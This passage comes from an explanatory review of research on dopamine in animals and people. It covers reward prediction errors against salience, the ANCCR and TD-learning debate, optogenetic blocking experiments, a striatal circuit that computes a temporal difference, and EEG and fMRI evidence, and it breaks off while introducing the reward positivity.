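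Kutlu and colleagues also added a new light to a tone that already predicted a shock. Dopamine release rose, even though the light didn't change the shock. This is evidence only against the idea that dopamine signals errors limited to predicting the shock. Kutlu and colleagues treat it as evidence against prediction errors in general, but the light was unexpected, so it would have produced a positive error in predicting sights and sounds.

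The switch from sugar to shocks is harder to explain with a mixture. The impact of the shock could outweigh the disappointment about the sugar, but that doesn't explain why the response to the sound grew on the next trial, when the sound was no louder and its value should have dropped. An increase in attention explains the larger response more naturally.

The researchers measured release as the area under each peak and stopped counting when the signal returned to its baseline. If release then fell below the baseline, their figures would not include the fall.

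### Separating sensory intensity from prediction error

Bouchard and colleagues tested directly for a mixture of value and salience signals, using fibres placed in four regions at once: the upper (dorsal) striatum, the lateral nucleus accumbens, the basolateral amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. The main results come from 14 sessions with seven mice. The dopamine sensor can also respond to noradrenaline, a related chemical, but silencing noradrenaline neurons reduced the prefrontal signal only slightly.

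Thirsty mice, with their heads held still, learned that a 1.5-second tone predicted 5 microlitres of water. The researchers then mixed five kinds of trial: water alone, water after the tone, the tone alone, an air puff to the face alone, and a puff after the tone instead of water. The puff was unwelcome, since the mice licked less in response to the tone on the trials that followed.

In the two striatal regions, dopamine release followed the standard pattern. It was higher after unexpected water than after expected water, and it fell below baseline when expected water didn't come. In the amygdala and prefrontal cortex, expectation didn't significantly change the response to water, and release rose when expected water didn't come. Air puffs increased release in all four regions. Only 4 of 50 recording sites showed a fall in release both after an air puff and after missing water.

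To separate the two components, Bouchard and colleagues modelled the signal in each region as

signal = β₀ + β(R) × R + β(S) × S

where R is the reward prediction error of a trial and S is its sensory intensity. The weights β(R) and β(S) show how much each one contributes in that region, and β₀ is a constant. The researchers assumed that a missing reward has no sensory intensity and that a puff is at least as intense as a drop of water. They let the data determine how much more intense it was, and how strongly the tone predicted water. They also halved negative prediction errors, because falls in the signal were about half as large as rises.

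The table uses their average estimates to show how such a mixture behaves. The weights are invented for illustration, and the calculation leaves out the constant and the rescaling of R and S that the researchers applied before fitting.

| Trial | R | S | Signal if β(R) = 1 and β(S) = 1 | Signal if β(R) = 0.3 and β(S) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, no tone | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| Tone, then water | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
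| Tone, then nothing | −0.41 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.12 |
| Air puff, no tone | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Tone, then air puff | −0.91 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

If prediction error and sensory intensity have equal weights, an air puff raises the signal less than unexpected water does, and the puff raises it even less after the tone. Bouchard and colleagues saw this pattern in both striatal regions. If prediction error has a small weight, the puff produces a larger signal than the water, as in the prefrontal cortex. A rise after an unpleasant event is therefore compatible with a signed prediction error, as long as sensory intensity also contributes to the signal.

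In the fitted model, the weight on sensory intensity did not differ significantly between regions, but the weight on prediction error was larger in the two striatal regions than in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex. The sensory component came about 50 milliseconds before the prediction-error component on average, consistent with the order found in single neurons.

The model does not easily explain why the signal rises in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex when water is omitted. A missing reward has zero sensory intensity and a negative prediction error, so only the model's constant can raise the predicted signal. The rise might reflect surprise. It might also be a lingering response to the tone, since the signal changed more slowly in these regions.

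In this model, air puffs have both the greatest sensory intensity and the most negative prediction errors, so the two variables are correlated (−0.62) and hard to separate. As a check, Bouchard and colleagues assumed that puffs carry no negative value of their own, so that any negative prediction error came only from the missing water. This weakened the correlation to −0.30, and the differences between regions hardly changed. They acknowledge that the prediction-error term could still include aversive surprise or a broader change in motivation. They also did not measure how intense the mice found the water and the puff. Long training should have reduced the effects of novelty and surprise, but the model has no separate term for either.

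In a further test, six of the mice received unannounced drops of 0.3, 1, 2.5, 5 or 10 microlitres. Release rose with the size of the drop in all four regions, though less consistently in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex. Bouchard and colleagues treat this as a change in value with sensory properties held constant, but larger drops also have more physical impact. Still, sensory intensity alone would not explain why the regions where release followed drop size most closely also had the largest prediction-error weights in the other task.

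Even before any event, small fluctuations in dopamine release tended to coincide between the two striatal regions, and between the amygdala and prefrontal cortex. The regions in each pair may share inputs, or some dopamine neurons may branch to both the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. A single neuron could then release dopamine in several regions, but the two pairs would still receive different mixtures of dopamine signals overall.

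### Loud noise and the conflict over the accumbens

Two other studies from 2026 found that accumbens dopamine fell after an unpleasant event. In *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum* (2026), Furuyama, Ono and colleagues first confirmed that mice dislike loud noise. The mice spent 31% of their time in a compartment when 85-decibel noise played there and 56% when it was quiet. The researchers then held the heads of other mice still and played ten half-second bursts in a row, at levels from 45 to 105 decibels.

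In nine mice, accumbens dopamine fell during the bursts, and fell further when the noise was louder. In six others, the first burst caused a steep rise, but dopamine fell during later ones. The researchers report in their results that this first rise grew with loudness, but write in their discussion that it did not. Either way, the rise disappeared quickly with repetition while the fall continued.

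In the tail of the striatum, which the previous section described as a target of threat-sensitive dopamine neurons, the same noise increased dopamine release. The first burst caused the largest rise, and louder bursts caused larger rises. Furuyama and colleagues take the changes in both regions as signs that the noise is unpleasant. The fall in the accumbens is stronger evidence for this, because a response to loudness alone should not reduce release. Loudness could explain the rise in the tail.

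In *Dopamine in the Nucleus Accumbens Signals Salience of Auditory Deviance*, Iizuka, Yamaki and colleagues (2026) recorded dopamine in freely moving rats. When they played six seconds of loud noise, accumbens dopamine rose briefly, peaking after about 0.1 seconds, and then fell almost four times as far below baseline as it had risen above it. It stayed low until the noise stopped, then rose again. If the noise became quieter halfway through, dopamine rose at that moment, and it rose more when the drop in loudness was larger. After the brief initial rise, dopamine therefore fell in response to an unpleasant sound and rose when the sound eased, as a signed value error would.

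In Kutlu and colleagues' experiment, the shock was due just as the tone ended, so the rise in dopamine on trials without a shock may have partly reflected relief or a response to the end of the tone.

Iizuka and colleagues also tested surprise without reward. They played a repeating sound and replaced it one time in ten with a different one, called an oddball, which produced a larger dopamine response. To find out whether rarity alone caused this, they played ten different sounds equally often, so that each was as rare as the oddball but there was no repeating pattern to break. The same sound produced a smaller response in this setting, though a difference this large would arise about 9% of the time by chance. This comparison is too weak to support their conclusion that breaking a pattern matters and rarity does not.

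The oddball response was measured from peak to trough, so a deeper trough counts as a larger response. Most of the increase seemed to come from a deeper trough, whereas perceived saliency, as Kutlu and colleagues describe it, should produce a higher peak.

Cross, Borland and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct subcircuits within the mesolimbic dopamine system encode the salience and valence*, studied fights between hamsters. They controlled who won by pairing some hamsters with a timid opponent and others with an aggressive one. In the accumbens core, brief peaks of dopamine became more frequent in both winners and losers. In the shell, the slowly changing level of dopamine rose in winners and fell in losers.

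| Study | Part of the accumbens | Unpleasant event | Change in dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutlu and colleagues | Core | Foot shock or quinine | Rise; the rise to shocks shrinks with repetition |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Lateral part | Air puff | Rise |
| Furuyama and colleagues | Mainly core | Loud noise | Fall, after a rise to the first burst in some mice |
| Iizuka and colleagues | Core and shell | Loud noise | Small brief rise, then a larger fall |
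| Cross and colleagues | Core | Losing a fight | More frequent brief peaks |
| Cross and colleagues | Shell | Losing a fight | Fall in the slow level |

Location explains part of this. Furuyama and colleagues suggest that their fibres may have picked up the early rise from the lower inner part of the shell, where other researchers have found rises after unpleasant events. In Iizuka and colleagues' rats, the early rise was relatively stronger towards the shell and the rise after the noise was relatively stronger towards the core, which fits this idea. But location can't explain why shocks increase dopamine in the core while noise decreases it there. Cross and colleagues concluded that the core carries salience and the shell carries valence, which also conflicts with the pattern in the rats. They compared brief peaks in the core with slow changes in the shell, so the difference could come from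 the timescale instead of the region.

The kind of event probably matters too. A shock or an air puff hits the body suddenly and could produce a sensory response large enough to hide a later fall in dopamine, especially with a slow sensor. A sound may produce a smaller early response and leave the fall visible. Kutlu and colleagues' way of measuring peaks would make a later fall even easier to miss. If this explanation is right, weak shocks and loud noises should produce similar patterns when researchers record both through the same fibre.

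Researchers disagree less about reward. In *Nucleus Accumbens Shell Dopamine Preferentially Tracks Information Related to Outcome Value*, Sackett, Saddoris and Carelli (2017) measured dopamine chemically with a fine carbon electrode. They trained rats to associate a light over one lever with one sugar pellet and a light over another with two. The two-pellet light caused a higher peak of dopamine in both the core and the shell of the nucleus accumbens. Brightness is unlikely to explain this, because the lights differed mainly in position and were swapped between rats. Release was higher overall in the shell, but the difference between the two lights did not differ significantly between core and shell. This is good evidence that release reflects the amount of predicted reward in both regions, but weaker evidence that the shell has a special role in tracking it.

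### ANCCR, a theory that looks backwards

In 2022, Namboodiri, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed an alternative to TD learning called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), in which dopamine marks events whose causes are worth looking for. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri gives the example of someone who feels ill after eating at a new restaurant, looks back for a cause, settles on the restaurant and avoids it in future. The person learns to predict by looking back, and looks back only because something meaningful has happened.

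Suppose a bell rings 20 times in an hour, and food arrives 10 times, always just after a bell. Whenever food arrives, the animal looks back and finds that a bell came first. It also needs to know how often a bell has just rung at any given moment, because a bell that rang constantly would precede every event. Once the animal identifies the bell as a likely cause of food, it can use the backward association to predict food from the bell. The chance of a bell before food is 1, and food is half as frequent as the bell, so the chance of food after a bell is 1 × 10/20 = 0.5.

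Once a cue reliably leads to food, dopamine marks the cue as meaningful too, so the animal can look for what came before it. In common experiments, this signal resembles a TD error. The signal is a form of salience, but it depends on what the animal has learned about cause and effect, not just on intensity or novelty.

Naoshige Uchida defends TD learning in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*. He points out that TD learning also looks back, since an error at one moment changes the value of earlier moments. In his view, the important difference is that a TD learner constantly estimates future reward, whereas ANCCR learns which events tend to come before meaningful ones.

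An experiment that his laboratory published in 2020 can separate the two. Mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward, and the researchers occasionally made them jump forwards or backwards. Suppose the reward is worth 10 units and the discount factor is 0.9. A position eight steps from the reward is then worth 4.30, and a position four steps away is worth 6.56. Ordinary steps produce no TD error once the mouse has learned these values. Jumps do:

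- A jump from eight steps away to four produces an error of 0.9 × 6.56 − 4.30 = +1.60.
- A jump from four steps away to eight produces an error of 0.9 × 4.30 − 6.56 = −2.69.

Dopamine in the accumbens rose briefly after forward jumps and fell briefly after backward ones. Jeong and colleagues claim that ANCCR can reproduce these results, but Uchida writes that the output of their code does not match the recordings. An independent simulation would be more convincing than either claim, since each side is defending its own work.

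Missing rewards provide another test. If one cue predicts a reward with 10% probability and another with 90%, the signed prediction errors when the reward is missing are −0.1 and −0.9 times its value. Dopamine falls further when the reward is missing after the 90% cue. According to Uchida, ANCCR can produce this difference only with extra assumptions that nobody has tested.

In 2025, Qian, Burrell and colleagues replied with new experiments that varied how closely cues and rewards were related. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, describes the dopamine responses as TD errors based on the animal's beliefs about the situation. Suppose free rewards start to arrive between cues, and the animal comes to value waiting at 0.4 units. A cue worth 1 unit then produces an error of 0.6 instead of 1. A model that gave waiting no value would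 miss this change. The commentary concludes that the results support TD learning against the recent challenges.

Namboodiri's broader objection also applies to this version. A TD model needs a description of the situations the animal distinguishes, and researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing it. If they choose the animal's beliefs after seeing its dopamine responses, they can explain many different results. The test is much stricter if they fix those beliefs in advance or infer them from behaviour alone.

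### Gradual rises on the way to a reward

When animals travel towards a reward, dopamine often climbs gradually, a pattern researchers call a ramp, even after the animals know the route well. In the corridor example, value climbs from 4.30 to 6.56 between eight and four steps from the reward, while the TD error stays at zero. Some researchers therefore concluded that dopamine encodes value itself. The jumps are evidence against that conclusion, because a value signal should move to a new level and stay near it, but the observed responses were brief.

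A lasting ramp is still a problem for standard TD learning. Namboodiri explains that a positive error near the reward should raise the value of earlier positions on the next trip, and that this should continue until the errors disappear.

A model from 2026 proposes that the brain estimates value in two ways. It gradually stores values from experience, and it can also work them out from knowledge of the route. In this dual-process model, the prediction error compares the old stored value with a mixture of both estimates for the next position:

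δ = r + γ[k × V(inferred, next) + (1 − k) × V(stored, next)] − V(stored, now)

where k sets how much weight the inferred value receives. Suppose an animal has just worked out that the corridor leads to 10 units of reward, but all its stored values are still 0. If k is 0.5, the error is 2.15 when the animal is eight steps away and 3.28 when it is four steps away, so the signal ramps up. The ramp should fade as the stored values catch up.

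In mice that ran repeatedly between two rewards, dopamine ramps faded over long training and returned when the researchers changed the rewards. The model also explains why a missing reward can shrink the ramp on the next visit even if the animal takes a different route, since the inferred value changes everywhere at once. Namboodiri and his colleagues report that ramps also match ANCCR's predictions, so observing a ramp isn't enough to distinguish between the theories.

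## Experiments that switch dopamine neurons on or off

Recordings and measurements of release show only what dopamine correlates with. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, its close match with the TD error still impresses newcomers to the field. But a signal can track prediction errors without causing learning. The brain might compute the error elsewhere and send a copy to the dopamine neurons while other cells do the learning. An unexpected reward also changes several things at once, including how closely the animal attends and how vigorously it approaches the food. To find out which of these depends on dopamine, researchers have to change dopamine without changing the rest of the event.

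Optogenetics can imitate a burst of firing that lasts a fraction of a second, which drugs can't do because they act for minutes or hours. Researchers inject a virus that carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into genetically modified rats or mice, in which only dopamine neurons make the protein. One protein makes the cells fire under blue light, and another silences them under green light. An optical fibre in the brain lets the researchers start or stop the firing at a chosen moment. Some control animals receive the same light but lack the protein, to check whether the light itself has an effect. Others receive the stimulation between trials, to check whether its timing matters.

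### Blocking in numbers

The main test uses blocking, in which an animal fails to learn about a new cue because an older one already predicts the reward. Suppose food is worth 1 unit, the learning rate is 0.1, and a tone has already reached a value of 1. When the experimenter adds a light with a value of 0, the two cues together predict 1 + 0 = 1, so the prediction error is δ = 1 − 1 = 0. Each pairing with food then adds 0.1 × 0 = 0, which leaves the light's value at 0.

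For a control animal that has never heard the tone, the same pair of cues predicts nothing at first, so the first error is 1 and each cue gains 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.8 and each cue gains 0.08. After ten trials the light has a value of about 0.45.

The trained animal will also learn about the light if the reward increases, which psychologists call unblocking. With 2 units of food in the second phase, the first error is 2 − 1 = +1, and the light again reaches about 0.45 after ten trials. Because dopamine neurons barely respond to the food in an ordinary blocking experiment, researchers can trigger a burst of dopamine activity when the food arrives and see whether the animal learns about the light.

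### Bringing back blocked learning

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) did this with rats in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. The rats spent 14 or 15 sessions learning that a sound meant sugar water at a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the rats still got sugar water. In the experimental group, the researchers also stimulated dopamine neurons for one second at 20 pulses per second with each delivery. A day later, they presented the light alone, without sugar water or stimulation, and measured how long the rats spent at the port.

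The first time the light appeared, the experimental rats spent more time at the port than either control group. The effect was less clear over the whole test, and the difference averaged over three presentations was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

In other rats, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the expected sugar water with plain water, and in a later experiment they withheld it. Control rats soon lost interest in the port. Rats that received three seconds of stimulation when the sugar water was due kept responding to the sound, though less than before. The day after the experiment with no liquid, they still responded faster and stayed in the port longer than control rats, though they received no stimulation that day.

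The stimulation could have worked in at least three ways. It could have added to the brain's own prediction error, made the sugar water more valuable, or made the moment more salient, so that the rats paid more attention and learned faster. The table shows how each would affect a single trial, given a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 unit and a sound that already has a value of 1.

| Effect of the stimulation | Change in the light's value when the reward comes as expected | Change in the sound's value when the reward is missing |
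|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.10 |
| Adds 0.5 to the prediction error | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Adds 0.5 to the value of the outcome | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Doubles the learning rate | 0 | −0.20 |

Extra salience of this kind predicts the wrong result in both experiments. In the blocking experiment it multiplies an error of zero, so it predicts no learning. When the reward is missing, it predicts that the rat will give up sooner, but Steinberg and colleagues saw rats give up later. Pearce and Hall's original theory avoids the first problem because attention multiplies the reward instead of the error, but it still predicts faster extinction. These results are good evidence against the idea that a dopamine burst only marks an event as worth attending to, although the researchers designed the experiments to answer a different question.

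Adding 0.5 to the prediction error (r − V) gives the same result as adding 0.5 to the reward's value (r), because (r − V) + 0.5 equals (r + 0.5) − V, so no single trial can distinguish the two.

### Telling an error from a reward

Steinberg and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that stimulating dopamine neurons makes a reward more valuable. They stimulated the neurons while rats drank one of two flavours of sugar water that the rats liked equally. After four sessions with each flavour, the rats still showed no preference. But they would also poke their noses into a hole just to get the stimulation, which suggests that they valued it.

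Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022) describe a more direct test in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*. The rats receive stimulation in both phases of a blocking experiment, not just the second. If stimulation acts as a reward, the rats should come to expect it in the first phase, and blocking should return. If it acts as a prediction error, they should learn about the new cue anyway.

The argument needs an extra assumption, which their models make explicit. In simplified form, the value model is

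δ = r + n − V

and the error model is

δ = (1 − n)(r − V) + n

where n, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the stimulation. In the error model, stimulation replaces part of the brain's own calculation instead of adding to it. With n = 1 it replaces all of it, so the error is +1 on every trial whatever the animal expects. In the value model with n = 1, the old cue reaches a value of 2 in the first phase, and the error in the second phase is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

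In a preliminary experiment with 15 rats, stimulation in the second phase alone restored learning, as both models predict. The main experiment had 36 rats in four groups. In the first phase, one sound or light, A, predicted sugar pellets and another, B, predicted nothing. In the second phase, a new sound, X, accompanied A, a control sound, Z, accompanied B, and pellets followed both pairs. The experimental group received stimulation with the pellets after A in both phases. Of the three control groups, one lacked the light-sensitive protein, one received stimulation between trials in both phases, and one received it between trials in the first phase and with the pellets after B and Z in the second.

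In the control groups, rats spent at least 10 percentage points less time at the food port during X than during Z, so blocking had occurred. In the experimental group, the difference was only 0.4 points. These rats had learned about X even though they had already received the stimulation on 96 trials with A. This result favours the error model.

The result is less conclusive than Usypchuk and colleagues suggest when they write that their data "settle this issue". The 95% confidence interval for the experimental group runs from 8.7 points less time during X to 7.8 points more, so it almost includes the deficit seen in the controls. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence (p = 0.02). Usypchuk and colleagues also argue that stimulation did not make the pellets more valuable, because rats stimulated after B and Z responded no more to Z than other rats did. But an added prediction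 error should also have strengthened learning about Z, unless the response was already close to its limit.

The assumption about n also matters. If n is 0.5, learning stops at a value of 2 in the error model and 1.5 in the value model, so enough training would make the stimulation fully expected in both. The experiment therefore separates the two models only if the stimulation overwhelms the brain's own signal. This experiment and the blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues each used only one strength of stimulation, so neither shows whether a burst twice as large produces twice as much learning.

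In *Dopamine and learning*, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) comment on what is probably the journal version of this experiment. They accept its conclusion that dopamine drives learning through a prediction error and not simply by changing how much the reward seems to be worth.

A prediction error can in principle explain why animals work for dopamine stimulation, since a positive error after a nose poke makes another nose poke more likely even if the stimulation is not pleasant. In the 2024 version of a 2022 preprint, Millard, Hoang and colleagues reported that rats made little effort for stimulation at 20 pulses per second, which is close to a natural burst, and that it did not give cues any value. They also reported that rats worked hard for stimulation at 50 pulses per second and treated it as a specific reward. Dopamine stimulation can therefore act as a teaching signal or as a reward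 depending on its strength, so results from strong stimulation may be a poor guide to natural bursts.

### What silencing does

A signed dopamine signal should be able to weaken learned responses as well as strengthen them. In 2016 Chun Yun Chang, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues reported that briefly silencing rats' dopamine neurons at the time of a reward had the same effect as a disappointing reward. The rats later responded less to the cues that had come before the reward. If dopamine only set the level of attention, silencing the neurons should have slowed learning without reversing its direction.

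In 2020, much of the team that later stimulated both phases also used silencing to study the burst that follows a cue. In TD learning this burst is an error, but it might instead carry the expectation that the brain later subtracts from the reward. The two ideas predict the same result in one experiment and different results in another.

In one experiment, rats heard a new sound before a light that already predicted food, but no food followed. Rats normally learn to respond to the sound too, because it is paired with the light. The researchers silenced dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds, starting half a second before the light. The rats responded less to that sound than to a control sound, for which the neurons were silenced between trials. The silencing could have reduced learning by removing either the prediction error or the expectation, so this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

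The other experiment tested blocking in the same 16 rats. If the burst carries the expectation, silencing it at the start of the old cue should make the food surprising again, with an error of 1 − 0 = 1, and the rats should learn about the new cue. If the burst is only an error, the expectation should survive the silencing, leaving the error at the food at 1 − 1 = 0 and blocking intact. The silencing did not affect blocking. A missing effect in 16 rats is modest evidence, but the two experiments' results together are hard to explain if the burst carries the expectation.

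### Learning about events that have no value

All of these experiments ended with food, so a rat that learned more might have learned either that the new cue was worth more or that it came before sugar pellets. An error in predicted value could drive only the first kind of learning, because the second requires an error in predicting which event comes next.

In 2017 Melissa Sharpe and colleagues ran the critical stage of their experiment without food. Rats learned that one neutral cue came before another. The researchers then added a third cue before the second, which the rats should have ignored because the first cue already predicted what followed. Dopamine stimulation at the start of the second cue made the rats learn about the added cue anyway. This learning showed only later, when the second cue had come to predict food and the added cue also made the rats look for food. In a follow-up,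 cues of this kind led rats to expect the right event but did not become valuable in themselves, since the rats would not work to obtain them. Keiflin (2019) found that dopamine stimulation also helps rats learn which reward is coming, not only its worth.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, looked for such errors in natural dopamine release. They presented fourteen rats with pairs of neutral cues, without food. Cue A always came before B, and C always came before D. At first all four cues produced similar peaks of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core and in the dorsomedial striatum, a region above it. The peaks shrank with repetition, as a novelty response would, but those to B and D shrank faster and further than those to A and C.

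Simple habituation can't explain the difference, because the rats had encountered all four cues equally often. In another five rats, the researchers reversed the order partway through a session, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once, while those to A and C became slightly smaller.

A novelty bonus could still produce most of this. If each new cue brings a bonus of 0.5, A comes to predict B's bonus, and an ordinary value error at B disappears. To test this kind of explanation, the researchers swapped the second cues in six more rats, so that D followed A and B followed C. If dopamine tracked only value, D would bring the same 0.5 that the rats expected from B, so there would be no error. The responses returned, which suggests that the signal depended on which cue came next.

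During later training with food, the same regions showed ordinary reward prediction errors. The signal therefore seems to cover both value and neutral events, and it depends on expectation in both cases. Costa and colleagues do not claim that errors about neutral events can be either positive or negative. A cell receiving this signal would need other information to distinguish an unexpected sound from an unexpected reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, propose another kind of error, about which action the animal takes.

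### Dopamine as the learning rate

Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman proposed a different role for dopamine in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They tracked the face and body movements of mice learning their first task, in which a sound came before a drop of water. The size of a mouse's early dopamine responses to water predicted how its behaviour later developed, but not how strongly its dopamine neurons came to respond to the sound. When the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons at strengths matched to natural responses, several results contradicted value learning. A simulated learner that directly adjusted its policy reproduced these results. In this learner, dopamine sets only the size of each change in behaviour, and another signal determines how the behaviour should change.

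A change in learning rate is hard to distinguish from a change in prediction error because the two are multiplied together, so doubling either has the same effect on learning. The two accounts differ when the error is negative. The slower extinction in Steinberg and colleagues' experiment fits an added error better, as does the result of silencing dopamine neurons at the time of a reward. But both results come from rats that already knew the task, and Coddington and colleagues' claim concerns animals that are still learning what to do.

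Laura Grima, Dudman and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 to mice that searched for water at six places in a two-metre arena, each with its own probability of reward. According to a summary on the blog AIb2.io, *Your Brain's Update Button Has a Dopamine Knob*, the mice distributed their visits according to these probabilities after about 100 rewarded choices. The model that best fitted their behaviour used a single learning rate for all six places, and this rate changed over time. Dopamine followed the rate in the accumbens core but not in the dorsomedial striatum. Changing accumbens dopamine with light sped up or slowed down learning, as the model predicted.

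By contrast, in another task where animals learned faster at some times than at others, dopamine release in the accumbens reflected the prediction error regardless of the learning rate, so some other mechanism must have changed the speed of learning. Differences between the tasks may partly explain the disagreement, as may the fitted models, since the learning rate and the prediction error are both high when an animal knows little about the odds.

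### Effects on behaviour in the moment

Dopamine could also change an animal's immediate behavior without teaching it anything. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, measured the small forces that mice exert while their heads are held still. They argue that dopamine in such tasks reflects how the animal is performing rather than what it is learning. This is a serious problem for interpreting recordings, because a mouse that gets an unexpected drop of water also moves differently from one that gets an expected drop. Experiments that test the animal a day later without stimulation are less affected, because any direct effect on movement should have worn off.

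Incentive salience, the pull of a cue, can also operate in the moment. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed that this pull can change without new learning. Their rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then used injections to give the rats a strong need for salt, which they had never felt before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the salt in their new state.

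A learner that stored only a value for the lever would have stayed away, because nothing had happened to correct that value. A learner that could work out the lever's value from its knowledge of salt and its current need would have approached. The experiment did not control dopamine, so it supports Berridge's description of "wanting" without showing that dopamine produces it.

In *The habenula governs the attribution of incentive salience to reward predictive cues*, Danna, Shepard and Elmer (2013) studied the habenula, a small brain structure that can suppress dopamine neurons when an expected reward is missing. They cut its output pathway in some rats and then paired a light with sugar pellets. These rats approached the light almost twice as often as the others did, but went to the food dish no more often. Stimulating the pathway while the light was on made rats approach the light less,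 again without affecting visits to the dish. A cue can therefore become more or less attractive without changing the animal's expectation of food, at least as measured by visits to the dish.

Unlike the instant change with salt, this difference developed as training went on. Rats with and without the cut approached the light equally often in the early sessions, so the cut probably altered something the rats learned. Danna and colleagues did not measure dopamine either.

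They also tested whether a cue's pull is graded. One light always led to a pellet, and another did so a third of the time. Normal rats approached both lights equally at first and came to prefer the more reliable one. Rats with the cut preferred the reliable light early in training but later approached both about equally. So in normal rats, a cue's pull depends on how likely the reward is, as one would expect if the pull were based on value.

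### A circuit that computes a temporal difference

If dopamine carries a TD error, some circuit has to subtract the earlier value from the present one. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for that circuit by replacing natural reward with stimulation of the dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens. They set the strength of the stimulation to match the dopamine response to a drop of water. Five mice smelled an odour that was usually followed by the stimulation. Over training, the odour began to raise dopamine itself, and dopamine dipped when the stimulation did not come.

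These learned changes were only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. The dopamine response to the stimulation also became smaller when the odour had predicted it. Calibrated stimulation therefore does not fully override the brain's own signal, although the error model in Usypchuk and colleagues' argument assumes that it does. Usypchuk and colleagues stimulated the midbrain directly and on both sides, so they may have come closer to overriding the signal.

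The learning changed one type of neuron in the striatum, the type that carries the D1 dopamine receptor. These D1 neurons came to fire more after the odour and stayed more active until the stimulation was due, but they did not respond to the dopamine itself, so their activity resembled a learned value. Campbell and colleagues then activated D1 neurons in seven different patterns in untrained mice and recorded how dopamine neurons responded.

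Dopamine rose briefly when the D1 neurons switched on, fell slightly below baseline while their firing stayed steady, and dropped when they switched off. The researchers could describe this with a filter that gives recent D1 activity a positive weight and slightly older activity a negative one. The positive and negative parts together set the discount factor, which the researchers estimated at 0.53 per second, so a reward loses almost half its value with each second of delay.

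Suppose the circuit compares activity every tenth of a second. The discount factor per step is then about 0.94. The table gives the TD error, γV(now) − V(before), when D1 activity stands for a value of 10 or 5 units and no reward arrives.

| Moment | Error when the value is 10 | Error when the value is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 activity starts | +9.4 | +4.7 |
| D1 activity stays steady | −0.6 | −0.3 |
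| D1 activity stops | −10 | −5 |

When the researchers drove D1 neurons at 5, 10 and 20 pulses per second, stronger stimulation produced larger rises in the dopamine signal at the start and larger falls at the end. This shows directly that a larger input makes the dopamine signal larger in both directions, which the blocking experiments could not show. However, the input was artificial, and the result concerns how the signal arises, not how much the animal learns from it.

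As a check with natural rewards, Campbell and colleagues used a drug to silence the lateral accumbens in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour. The dopamine neurons then responded much more to the expected water and less to the odour, while their response to unexpected water did not change. Silencing the lateral accumbens seems to have removed much of the expectation that the brain normally subtracts from its response to a reward.

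*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) includes reactions to the study from other researchers. Kauê Costa pointed out that the training changed the mice's facial movements, and that a change in their choices would be stronger evidence that this circuit is enough for learning. The mice were also awake, so other brain regions could have contributed. Vijay Namboodiri said that the findings do not fully rule out his rival theory, ANCCR, which also involves a difference between the present state and the previous one. Nathaniel Daw called the study beautiful but noted that it is still unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth.

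## Brain signals of reward and surprise in people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes or optical fibres deep into a healthy person's brain, so most human evidence comes from two indirect methods. One, electroencephalography (EEG), records voltages through a cap of about 60 electrodes on the scalp. These voltages come mainly from large groups of cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. EEG can time a response to within milliseconds, but each electrode picks up signals from many places. It also can't detect the dopamine neurons, which are too few and too deep.

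Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the change in blood oxygen that follows brain activity. It shows where activity occurs to within a few millimetres, but the blood takes several seconds to respond. A fast response to an event's salience and a response to its value a fifth of a second later would therefore merge in the scan. Diederen and Fletcher add that only some of the cells in the two midbrain clusters are dopamine neurons, and that the clusters' position varies from person to person. Positron emission tomography scans can measure dopamine activity, but they are much too slow to detect a burst.

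Drug experiments provide some evidence that fMRI signals depend on dopamine. In one experiment that Diederen and Fletcher describe, volunteers took either L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, or haloperidol, which blocks dopamine's effects. The L-DOPA group had larger prediction-error signals in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and won more money. However, these drugs affect the whole brain for hours, so the result doesn't show that the scanner was measuring dopamine bursts.

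### A voltage shift after feedback

About a quarter of a second after people learn the outcome of a guess, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp is more negative if the news is bad than if it is good. Researchers named this difference the feedback-related negativity because they thought bad news caused it. As *Action or Stimulus* explains, later work suggested that most of the difference comes from a positive voltage after rewards, which is why many researchers now call it the reward positivity. Below, "reward positivity" means the voltage after good feedback minus the voltage after bad feedback.

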